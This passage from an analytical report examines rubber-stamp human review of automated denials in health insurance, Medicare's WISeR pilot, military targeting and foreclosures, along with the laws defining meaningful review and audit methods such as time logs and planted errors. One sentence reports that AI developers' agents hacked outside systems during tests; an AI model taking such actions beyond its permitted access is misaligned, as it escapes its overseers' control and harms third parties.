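None of this proves that the organisations kept their reviews for the sake of appearances. Counting cases costs less than finding errors, so a company with no interest in appearances might also measure only speed. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names before it let them rely on Lavender, a step that an organisation concerned only with appearances could have skipped. Concern for appearances is probably a better explanation of why organisations describe their reviews so generously in public than of how they set the time for each case.

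### When a signature loses nothing

The most favourable explanation is the insurers' own, that when a rule is simple and correct, reading each file adds cost and delay without changing the answer. This is a good argument when the rule detects duplicate bills, and Ronald Hirsch extends it to medical rules by comparing PXDX with a payroll system.

It partly applies to foreclosures too. Most of the homeowners had presumably missed their payments, and the company's records showed how much they owed, so a careful signer would have confirmed the figures in most cases. But the missing mortgage assignment shows that an affidavit could hide a gap in the company's case, and a signer who never checked could not know which affidavits did.

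The argument hardly applies to nH Predict or Lavender. Both produced estimates, and the reviewer was supposed to add facts about the individual that the estimate left out.

Cigna defends its doctors' review as real and does not say the doctors are unnecessary. An insurer sure of its list could show regulators an audit and ask them to drop the required signature. But Cigna would find it awkward to tell a court that the review was pointless, because its plans promised members a doctor's decision.

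Of the four explanations, the legal one is the most convincing for the insurers and the mortgage companies, and redundancy probably accounts for many denials in which a quick signature did no damage. But a law that requires a signature doesn't stop a company from also paying for a careful review. Companies skip that review mostly because few of their mistakes have consequences for them.

### How rare appeals make thin review pay

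HealthCare.gov insurers denied roughly 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or 0.3%, according to KFF. At least 5,881 of the denials that insurers upheld went to an outside reviewer, or about 7 for every 100,000 claims denied. The true numbers are somewhat higher because the government withholds very small counts.

Many denials don't call for an appeal, such as when a doctor's office sends the same bill twice. The 85 million claims exclude those that the insurer first refused but paid after the office resubmitted them. Some patients also don't know that they can appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew they had this right.

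Thin review is cheaper for a company if

c > e × a × k

where c is the extra cost of reviewing one denial carefully, e is the share of denials that such a review would find to be wrong, a is the share of those wrong denials that patients would otherwise appeal, and k is what each appeal costs the company.

Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, so c is $25. Suppose also that one denial in ten is wrong and an appeal costs the company $500. These figures are invented, but the appeal rates in the first and third rows of the table are real. The rate in the second row is Cigna's own forecast for PXDX.

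| Share of wrong denials appealed | Expected cost of appeals per denial | Cost per appeal at which careful review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (HealthCare.gov) | $0.15 | $83,333 |
| 5% (Cigna's PXDX estimate) | $2.50 | $5,000 |
| 20% (Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans) | $10 | $1,250 |
| 50% | $25 | $500 |

On these assumptions, careful review saves the company money only if patients appeal more than half of the wrong denials. The real appeal rates cover all denials, and people probably appeal wrong ones more often than correct ones, which also makes reversal rates a poor guide to error rates. But even if people on HealthCare.gov were ten times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one, they would appeal only about 1.6% of the wrong ones, and the expected cost would be 79 cents.

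The inequality also leaves out the amount of the claim. An insurer that pays claims from its own funds keeps the money whenever a wrong denial stands. If a test costs $350, one denial in ten is wrong, and 5% of the wrong denials are successfully appealed, the insurer gains an average of about $33 per denial from its mistakes. Reviewing carefully would therefore cost it that $33 as well as the $25. When an employer pays the claims, the employer gets the saving, although an insurer may win more business by offering it.

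A lawsuit or a scandal could change the result. At the rate reported for early 2022, Cigna's doctors would sign 1.8 million PXDX denials a year, and a $25 review of each would cost $45 million. If skipping the reviews led to a scandal once in ten years, the scandal would have to cost more than $450 million for the reviews to save money, ignoring the small savings on appeals. The robo-signing settlement shows that a scandal can cost that much. But a manager with an annual budget would see the $45 million cost right away and might leave before the bill for a scandal arrived.

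American negligence law contains a similar test, the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The main difference is that this formula counts harm to the victim. If one denial in ten wrongly leaves someone with a $350 bill, the expected harm is $35 per denial, more than the cost of a $25 review. The review can therefore lose the insurer money and still be worth its cost when patients' losses are counted too. The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth are not about negligence, so those courts don't have to apply this test.

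### Whether high stakes keep people in control

One reason for optimism is that organisations have the most to lose from careless automation when the stakes are high. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that people and organisations will keep most of the control.

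Narayanan and Kapoor argue that complex models are adopted slowly partly because they fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Regulation slows adoption further. When Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

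They also expect self-interest to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on sign-offs to control automated decisions. They prefer controls such as audits, automatic stops, and software that passes uncertain cases to a person. They write that a person who must approve every decision tends to become a "rubber stamp", or else the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is no evidence of human control, but the example doesn't refute their argument, because they predicted this kind of sign-off.

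The insurance cases are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from self-interest. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see it and knows which company to blame. When an insurer wrongly refuses a blood test, the patient knows who refused it but often doesn't know that the refusal was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this kind of difference when they contrast transport with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. They also accept that companies neglect safety when the harm falls on others, and they propose regulation that makes the company pay. The remaining dispute is whether regulators will do this before the practice has become routine.

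Slow adoption of advanced AI also offers only limited reassurance, because simple systems have already reduced professionals' decisions to a formality. PXDX only compares codes with a list, and the Polish system added up scores. The same list of 50 uses supports this point as well as the original one, since organisations evidently found old statistical methods good enough for important decisions.

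The essay explicitly excludes military AI, so Lavender and Maven are not counterexamples to it. They do count against extending its optimism to war. According to the Israeli officers, pressure for more targets made the checks shorter, even though lives were at stake.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They were discussing AI developers whose agents had hacked outside systems during tests. That is a very different failure from a hurried insurance denial, but in both cases a company had reasons to be careful and wasn't careful enough. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how such companies govern themselves.

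That relies heavily on governments. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues for ordinary policymaking over emergency restrictions but concedes that the American government isn't very good at it. It reports no concrete federal action yet, even on audits and transparency, which both sides of the debate support. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls institutions an important source of stability but says they need serious reform. This position is more modest than expecting high stakes alone to keep people in control, and the cases support it better.

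Some evidence supports the optimists. Cigna, UnitedHealth and the Israeli military all insist that people make the decisions, and none has openly claimed a right to decide without human involvement. Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused people of fraud with no human involvement, was an exception. Exposure has also led patients to sue Cigna and UnitedHealth, a Senate subcommittee to obtain figures that insurers don't normally disclose, and California to pass a law on who may deny care. Regulators have also begun to ask for more data. According to KFF, insurers on HealthCare.gov had to publish figures on prior authorization by 31 March 2026, and for the 2027 plan year they must report on claims they decide before treatment.

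These corrections came late. Cigna was already adding tests to the PXDX list in 2014, and the public learned of the process only in 2023. But the signatures helped people discover what had happened. Cox saw the same name on several foreclosure documents and could question the man it belonged to. Reporters could compare Cigna's doctors because the company recorded how many cases each had handled. If the software had refused those claims without a doctor, reporters would have had no review time to calculate and nobody to ask about it.

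## What the law counts as human review

A rule that a doctor must sign a refusal helps outsiders trace the decision, but it does little for the patient if the doctor may sign without reviewing the case. In recent years, lawmakers, regulators and judges in the United States and Europe have therefore tried to describe what the reviewer must do besides sign. Some tests concern the reviewer's qualifications, while others concern the evidence the reviewer must consider or the reviewer's freedom to disagree.

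| Law or programme | Who reviews | What they must consider | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | A physician or other qualified professional | The patient's history, the doctor's advice and clinical notes | A forecast alone cannot justify ending care |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent professional | The patient's history and circumstances, and the doctor's advice | Software may not deny, delay or change care |
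| Arizona's HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Each denial individually | "Independent medical judgment" |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | A contractor's clinician, for refusals | Whether the request meets Medicare's criteria | The clinician makes the final decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence | All relevant data, under regulators' guidelines | Power to change the decision |
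| EU AI Act | People with competence, training and authority | The system's output and its limits | Power to override the output |
| Britain's 2025 Act | A person | No fixed list | Involvement must be "meaningful" |

None of them sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

### Medicare's rule for private insurers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule in April 2023 on how Medicare Advantage insurers decide what is medically necessary. It applies to coverage from 1 January 2024, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Utilization Management and Use of AI* (2024). The rule requires insurers to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant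 expertise must review the decision.

In February 2024, CMS explained how this applies to algorithms, apparently because of the lawsuits against insurers, according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. Insurers may use software to assist them. But an algorithm "would not be compliant" if it decides from a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history", the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes, according to the guidance quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges.

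One of CMS's examples closely resembles nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't stop paying because of the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. Under this guidance, UnitedHealth could not stop paying for the patient on intravenous medicine merely because the predicted 13.2 days had passed.

The guidance restricts the reasons for a decision but doesn't restrict how an employer rewards its staff. A care coordinator could reassess every patient, as CMS requires, and still know that each extra day counted against a 1% agreement target. CMS can audit insurers, fine them and stop them from enrolling new members. But an auditor who reads only the patient's file will find medical reasons for the denial. The auditor would also need to see the staff's performance goals to discover the pressure behind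 it.

### What states have added to the signature

California already had a rule on who may refuse care on medical grounds before it passed SB 1120. The patients suing Cigna invoke that rule, and the California Assembly's analysis of the bill summarises it. SB 1120, which became law in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025, requires the physician or other professional to decide by "reviewing and considering" the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and it must not "supplant" the professional's decision.

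SB 1120 applies to artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so Cigna's argument that PXDX is too simple to be AI would not help it. The law also covers decisions made "prior to, retrospectively, or concurrent with" treatment (California Legislature, 2025), including refusals to pay for a test the patient has already had. A medical director who sees only billing codes would struggle to show that they had considered the patient's circumstances. Regulators enforce the law mainly through inspections and penalties. A wilful violation of the act that governs most of the state's health plans is also a crime, according to the California Legislature's *Health care coverage* (2024).

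Arizona law already required the medical director who refused a treatment to sign the written denial, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives (2025). An earlier version of HB 2175 would have banned the use of AI to deny care, but legislators dropped the ban, and the final law, in force since 1 July 2026, doesn't mention AI. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization as medically unnecessary, the medical director must "individually review the denial", exercise "independent medical judgment" and not "rely solely on recommendations" from any other source, according to the text from the Arizona Legislature.

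This wording would make it hard to defend signing 50 denials with one click. It also covers recommendations from nurses, such as the ones Debby Day had to check at Cigna. But the law requires the director to review "the denial" without specifying which records they must open. A director who looked at one screen per claim for five seconds could argue that each review was individual, though the insurer would then have to explain how anyone can form an independent medical judgment in that time.

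Small differences in wording matter in the other states' laws too:

- Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, bars insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for refusing care as unnecessary. If a doctor glances at the recommendation and signs, the insurer can argue that AI was not the sole basis.
- Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, forbids AI tools to replace the health professional's role in the decision. A court would have to decide what that role is.
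- Texas, since September 2025, has forbidden reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". This is much stricter, because a doctor's signature does not cure a denial that software partly made. Insurers can still argue about whether a recommendation is part of the decision or only information for it.

All these laws have large gaps. States generally cannot regulate the many employer plans that pay medical bills from the employer's own money, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A patient in California may therefore have less protection from SB 1120 than a neighbour with the same insurer but a different type of plan.

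The federal government has also tried to restrict state laws on AI in general. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft federal legislation to override them. His executive order does not itself repeal any state law. Arizona's law is probably the least exposed, because it regulates medical directors and doesn't mention AI.

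### Denials with no review at all: the UMR lawsuit

For employer plans that states can't regulate, the Labor Department can enforce ERISA, the federal law that the patients suing Cigna also rely on. In July 2023, the department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers health plans for more than 2,000 employers. It alleged that UMR had refused emergency care claims based on diagnosis codes alone. The legal test is whether a sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have thought it was an emergency, which a final diagnosis can't show. For example, someone with severe chest pain may go to hospital fearing a heart attack and learn that it was indigestion.

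The department also alleged that UMR had refused all claims for urine drug tests as medically unnecessary without deciding whether any of them were necessary. The refusal rate was good evidence of this, because it is hard to argue that anyone considered the individual patients when every claim was refused. At Cigna, by contrast, a doctor did sign each PXDX denial, and the dispute is over whether signing counts as deciding.

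UMR settled for about $20 million. The case shows that the government doesn't need a new law on AI to make a company pay for refusing claims without review. But the settlement did not establish how much review would have been enough.

### Medicare's own experiment with AI and sign-off

While CMS was limiting how private insurers use algorithms, it introduced AI into the government-run part of Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and some knee surgery. In each state, a private technology company reviews requests for these services.

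CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out the process:

1. A doctor who plans one of these treatments can ask for approval in advance. If the doctor doesn't ask, the contractor reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.
2. The contractor can use software to approve a request without any human review.
3. If the contractor wants to refuse, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review the case.
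4. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
5. The doctor can also treat the patient despite the refusal and submit a claim. If Medicare refuses to pay, the doctor or patient can appeal.

When CMS (2025) announced the programme, it promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to refuse a request. Records that the digital rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that, before the programme started, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The rule was already useful at that point, because it barred a contractor with faulty software from refusing every request automatically.

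The clinician works for the contractor, however, and the contractor earns money when it refuses. CMS pays it a share of what Medicare saves. In simplified form, the payment for one refused request is

B × (1 − δ) × r × q

where B is the average amount Medicare used to spend on such a treatment in the region. The discount δ is the share of such claims that Medicare refused before WISeR, r is the contractor's share of the savings, and q reduces the payment if its quality score is low. EFF's lawsuit puts r at up to 20%, according to Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

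Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $2,000, δ is 3% and r is 20%. A contractor with a good score then earns $388 for refusing the request and nothing for approving it. If the contractor refuses and later approves the same request, or Medicare pays after an appeal, the contractor also ends up with nothing and has to bear the cost of any further review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a reason to get the first decision right. That works when doctors resubmit, but if they give up, a wrong refusal earns the contractor as much as a correct one.

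Appeals add less protection than they seem to, because nobody can appeal a refused request until a provider has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. A surgeon who performs a $2,000 procedure after a refusal risks not getting paid, and the patient may have to agree to cover the bill. Many surgeons will presumably resubmit the request or cancel the procedure instead.

CMS also audits the contractors' decisions and scores them for accuracy and speed. EFF found in the programme's data reporting guide that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Even if the maximum cut applied to all its payments, a contractor with 1,000 correct refusals could earn more than a competitor with only those correct refusals by adding 112 wrong ones that nobody reversed, ignoring the cost of reviews. CMS can also order a corrective action plan, withhold payments or expel the contractor, and these threats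 probably deter contractors more than the score does.

Under WISeR, the clinician's signature is the last check on a company that earns nothing by approving care. The case for paying contractors this way is that unnecessary surgery can injure patients, and the companies that normally process Medicare claims recover their reviewing costs whether or not they find waste.

### What happened in WISeR's first months

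Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The refusals weren't necessarily wrong, since CMS had chosen treatments it suspected doctors of overusing.

Figures from Texas are more informative about review, but they are ambiguous. The contractor there initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis described by AASM, an association of sleep doctors. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage is 92%. If the 62% came from software alone, human reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 refusals it proposed, or 58%. Such a high rate would suggest that the clinicians examined the requests carefully. But if clinicians had already signed off on the 38 refusals and reversed 22 only after doctors resubmitted the requests, the initial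 sign-off was a poor check.

Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about their performance (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it had three days to make an initial decision. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews.

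Most of the problems in these letters are delays and missing paperwork, which CMS can detect from dates alone. Auditors have to read a case to find out whether a clinician considered it properly. A contractor that hurries its clinicians in response to complaints about delay may therefore improve the part of its performance that CMS can see most easily.

Delays also harm patients whose requests are eventually approved. Hanson reports that in a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection for his back pain because nobody had told him before his first trip that he needed approval.

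Doctors performed fewer of the targeted treatments. A study by Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026, as Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports:

| Change in treatments | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the programme | −22% | −4% |
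| Services CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the larger drops above it. But the effect faded in the second quarter, and the study could not establish whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. Patients whose doctors never applied because the paperwork seemed too much trouble also count towards the drop, though no reviewer saw their cases.

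The programme's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to repeal the notice in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The current government funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could use its replacement to stop WISeR. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS had still not released comprehensive data on the programme.

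### When a European decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is not specific to medicine, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

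A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee sign, because the decision would no longer be "solely" automated. Guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are meant to prevent this. They require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It said that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established how qualified the employees were, and nobody had spoken to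 the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

Uber lost partly because it had to prove that the review was real, and it controlled most of the evidence. Patients suing an American insurer usually have to prove that the review wasn't real, using documents they get from the insurer. The ruling entitled the drivers to an explanation of the automated decisions, but it didn't establish that they were innocent. A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly.

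In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

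The Uber judges asked whether reviewers had done enough, whereas the court in SCHUFA based its ruling on the score's influence. A high agreement rate therefore matters legally, even though it can't show whether the score or the reviewer is any good. If a forecast almost always determined when a European insurer stopped paying for nursing home care, the forecast's developer could come under Article 22 even if the insurer's doctors signed every denial. The SCHUFA court did not say how strong the influence must be, so it is less clear whether Article 22 covers software that reviewers follow 80% of the time.

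### The AI Act and Britain's "meaningful" involvement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out a more detailed duty of human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

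Even then, it would not cover every system like those in the American cases. The list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits and health services, so a European version of WISeR would probably qualify. For private health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing but not the refusal of claims. PXDX might not count as AI under the Act, which generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR is broader in this respect because it also covers automated processing that doesn't involve AI.

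Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act also made it easier to automate important decisions, provided people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health information.

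The regulator has considerable room to interpret the word "meaningful". In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office says reviewers must actively weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. An organisation therefore has to explain a high rate of agreement, but the rate alone doesn't prove that its reviews are inadequate, which is close to the approach in the Uber case.

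### Deadlines but no minimum time

The many time limits in these rules protect people from long waits but not from hasty reviews. WISeR contractors have three days for an initial decision. California's health plans generally have five business days for a standard request, and since January 2026 Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days. An insurer can meet all of these deadlines by leaving a request in a queue for two days and then reviewing it for two seconds. An insurer with too few reviewers even has a reason to shorten each review so that it can meet the deadline.

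A four-minute quota is therefore not illegal in itself under any of the laws in the table, but it can make compliance impossible in a particular case. A doctor who reads 240 words a minute can read 960 words in four minutes, but would need more than 12 minutes to read a 3,000-word file in full. Doctors can skim, and not every page matters, but if a law lists what they must consider, rather than only requiring a signature, a court can compare that material with the time they spent.

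In practice, the time reviewers spend becomes evidence of whether they reviewed the decision, which is how Judge Drozd used the alleged 1.2 seconds in the Cigna lawsuit. Military lawyers also have no minimum review time to rely on. People therefore have to argue about each system separately, usually after the harm has happened, and the outcome may depend on whether the organisation recorded how long its reviewers took.

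An unusual provision in Britain's 2025 Act lets ministers specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. They could, for example, exclude batch sign-off or require a minimum review time for one type of decision, without a new Act of Parliament.

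## How to detect empty review and prevent it

A legal duty to review cases properly works only if someone can check whether reviewers do it. A signature can't show this, because it looks the same whether the reviewer read the whole file or none of it. Better evidence comes from the time reviewers spend, the recommendations they change, the errors planted to test them that they catch, and the decisions a second reviewer reaches on the same cases.

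### Time logs and override rates

Software can record when a reviewer opens and closes each case. A reviewer who closes a 3,000-word file after ten seconds can't have read it. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is a little harder to fake.

Auditors should look at the time spent on each case as well as the average. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds and then spends 12 minutes on each of ten others averages two minutes per case.

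A low override rate can mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive, and a reviewer told to disagree more often can raise the rate by changing a few recommendations at random. Override rates are most useful for comparing reviewers whose cases are randomly assigned. If one reviewer changes 1% of recommendations and the others change 8%, the difference probably comes from the reviewers rather than the cases, though someone still has to find out who is right.

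### Planting errors in the queue

A more direct test is to put cases with known errors into a reviewer's normal work. An insurer could take old denials that an independent doctor found to be wrong, change the names and send them through the queue again. The insurer would have to make sure no letter went out to a patient, and an army would need to be even more certain that nobody could bomb a planted target.

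If a reviewer catches a share d of all errors, and each planted case is an independent test, the chance of missing all n of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ

A reviewer who catches half of all errors has a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) of missing ten out of ten, while one who signs everything without reading will miss all of them.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of missing all of 10 | Chance of missing all of 60 |
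|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 5% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Ten planted cases are enough to distinguish an absent reviewer from a mediocre one, but not from a very poor one. Measuring a 50% detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 cases. The test also needs some correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

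Reviewers can beat the test if they recognise the planted cases or warn each other about them. An organisation can also inflate its detection rate by planting only obvious errors. If it plants many errors, reviewers may become more alert than usual, which is good for patients but raises the measured detection rate above its normal level.

Planted cases are still a proposal in cervical smear reading, the field that has regulated reviewers' workload most closely. *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes a suggestion by the pathologists Andrew Renshaw and Tarik Elsheikh to mix slides with known abnormalities into routine work, which laboratories rarely did at the time. American smear readers take formal proficiency tests, but these use unusually clear slides. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty said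 the main effect was that people had become better at taking the test.

### A second opinion on a random sample

In a blind re-review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision or the software's recommendation. This tests the first reviewers on real errors instead of planted ones, and it includes cases where nobody appealed.

Second reviewers also miss errors. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites a published estimate that a second reading of smears finds only 30% of the abnormalities the first reading missed. If re-review caught 30% of errors and found them in 2% of cases, the true error rate would be nearly 7%.

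Reviewers can also disagree without either being clearly wrong. Federal inspectors re-read 1,200 random slides from Central Pathology, a large laboratory in the Los Angeles suburb of Tarzana, and judged that it had misdiagnosed 45, or nearly 4%. Central Pathology sent those 45 to an outside laboratory, which reached different results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*. A fairer check would have mixed the disputed slides with undisputed ones and hidden which were which. An organisation can also bias a re-review by choosing the sample itself or by hiring a second reviewer who depends on the organisation for work.

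### The "Pap mill" scandal

The clearest precedent for limiting a reviewer's caseload is the Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer and its early signs. A *cytotechnologist*, or screener, examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. If the screener finds nothing abnormal, the patient usually gets a normal result, and nobody looks at the slide again.

In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported that cut-rate laboratories known as "Pap mills" gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the slide or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. At a Senate hearing in January 1988, witnesses said that 20% to 40% of results might be inaccurate, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The testimony was part of a campaign for stricter rules, and other doctors put the usual error rate at 5% to 20%.

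Two women in Wisconsin, Karin Smith and Dolores Geary, died of cervical cancer after the Chem-Bio laboratory reported their smears as normal. An expert told an inquest that the slides showed unmistakable cancer. The district attorney said that the laboratory paid by the slide, made no random quality checks and let one screener read 20,000 to 40,000 slides a year, when professional standards recommended at most 12,000, according to Carlson's *Murder Charges Urged In Fatal Misdiagnosis*. Over 250 eight-hour working days, 40,000 slides is 160 a day, or three minutes each. A judge later fined Chem-Bio the maximum of $20,000 for reckless homicide and called the fine "absolutely inadequate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Fined in Fatal Pap-Smear Case*.

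California already had a limit, but it didn't work. Laboratories could not ask screeners to read more than 75 slides a day, but screeners could volunteer to read more, and many did because they earned extra for each slide. Others took a second job. The president of the state's cytotechnologists' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs and each read a total of 150 to 250 slides a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*.

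### A cap, a second look and a look back

Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. The main professional bodies opposed the law, arguing that none of the laboratories responsible had their accreditation, and regulators began enforcing it only in September 1992, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). The current regulation, as published by eCFR, the online code of federal rules, combines several measures:

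- A screener may read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. Someone who reads for four hours may read only 50.
- The limit covers all of a screener's employers together, which closes California's second-job loophole.
- The laboratory must not use 100 as a performance target. A supervisor must set a limit for each screener based on their accuracy and reconsider it at least every six months.
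- A second person must re-read at least 10% of the cases judged negative before the patients get their results. The selection must include random cases and patients at higher risk.
- When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must re-examine her normal slides from the past five years, if it still has them.
- The laboratory must record how many slides each person reads and how many hours they spend on them.

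The cap works out at an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, slightly more than Cigna's four minutes for a prior authorization. CLIA penalises laboratories whose screeners work faster than the cap allows, whereas Cigna's scorecard penalised doctors for taking longer.

Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. A screener who daydreams for the full 4.8 minutes complies with the cap, but the 10% re-reading may expose the missed abnormalities. The five-year review looks for errors among patients who turned out to be ill, where errors are likely. Whenever an outside doctor overturns a denial, an insurer could similarly re-examine its earlier denials of the same treatment.

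### How to count a slide that a machine has read first

In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects 22 areas for the screener to look at. If all 22 look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative. Otherwise, they must read the whole slide.

The FDA relied on thin evidence when it doubled the limit for this system to 200 slides a day. The highest average in the manufacturer's trial, 230 slides a day, came from someone who worked only four and a half hours a day, and the figure was scaled up to eight hours. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that nobody in the trial read that many.

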